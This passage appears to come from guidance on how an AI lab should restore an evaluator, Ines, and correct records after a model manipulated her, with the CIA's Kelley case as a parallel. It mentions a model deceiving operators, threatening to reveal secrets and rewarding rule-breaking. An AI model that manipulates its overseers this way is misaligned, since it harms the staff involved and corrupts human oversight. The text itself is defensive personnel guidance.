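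How much authority an operator gets back should depend on how the model influenced her. An operator who was deceived may need only the facts and a few weeks of checks. One who acted under threat can return once the threat no longer works, for instance because the lab already knows the secret the model threatened to reveal. An operator who took a reward for breaking a rule should go through the ordinary misconduct procedure. If Ines returns without authority over monitoring and secretly tries to contact the agent again, the lab would have good grounds to make that limit permanent or dismiss her.

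Closing the file does not correct every record of the suspicion. Investigators should keep a list of everyone they told about it, so that the lab can tell them the outcome. Investigators had told Kelley's family and colleagues that he was a spy, but his son learned of Hanssen's arrest from a morning newscast. The lab should restrict access to the case file and keep it apart from the operator's personnel file. It should also remove the case from any automated system that scores employees, or an old false alarm will make the next one look like part of a pattern. If engineers trained a detector on her logs as an example of a compromised operator, they should correct that label too. She may be able to demand some of these corrections under European data-protection law.

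Someone who learns that a model deceived her is likely to feel foolish and may start to doubt decisions that were sound. Her manager can show her the relevant conversations, explain how the false statements fitted into them, and tell her if the model misled other people too. The lab should offer counselling without making it a condition of return. It should also give her real work straight away, because a capable evaluator with nothing to do will reasonably conclude that nobody trusts her.

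She may be useful in training other staff, as Kelley was at the CIA, because she can describe how the deception felt while it was working. The lab should ask her privately and accept a refusal. Using her case without permission would probably identify her to everyone on the team, even with her name removed.
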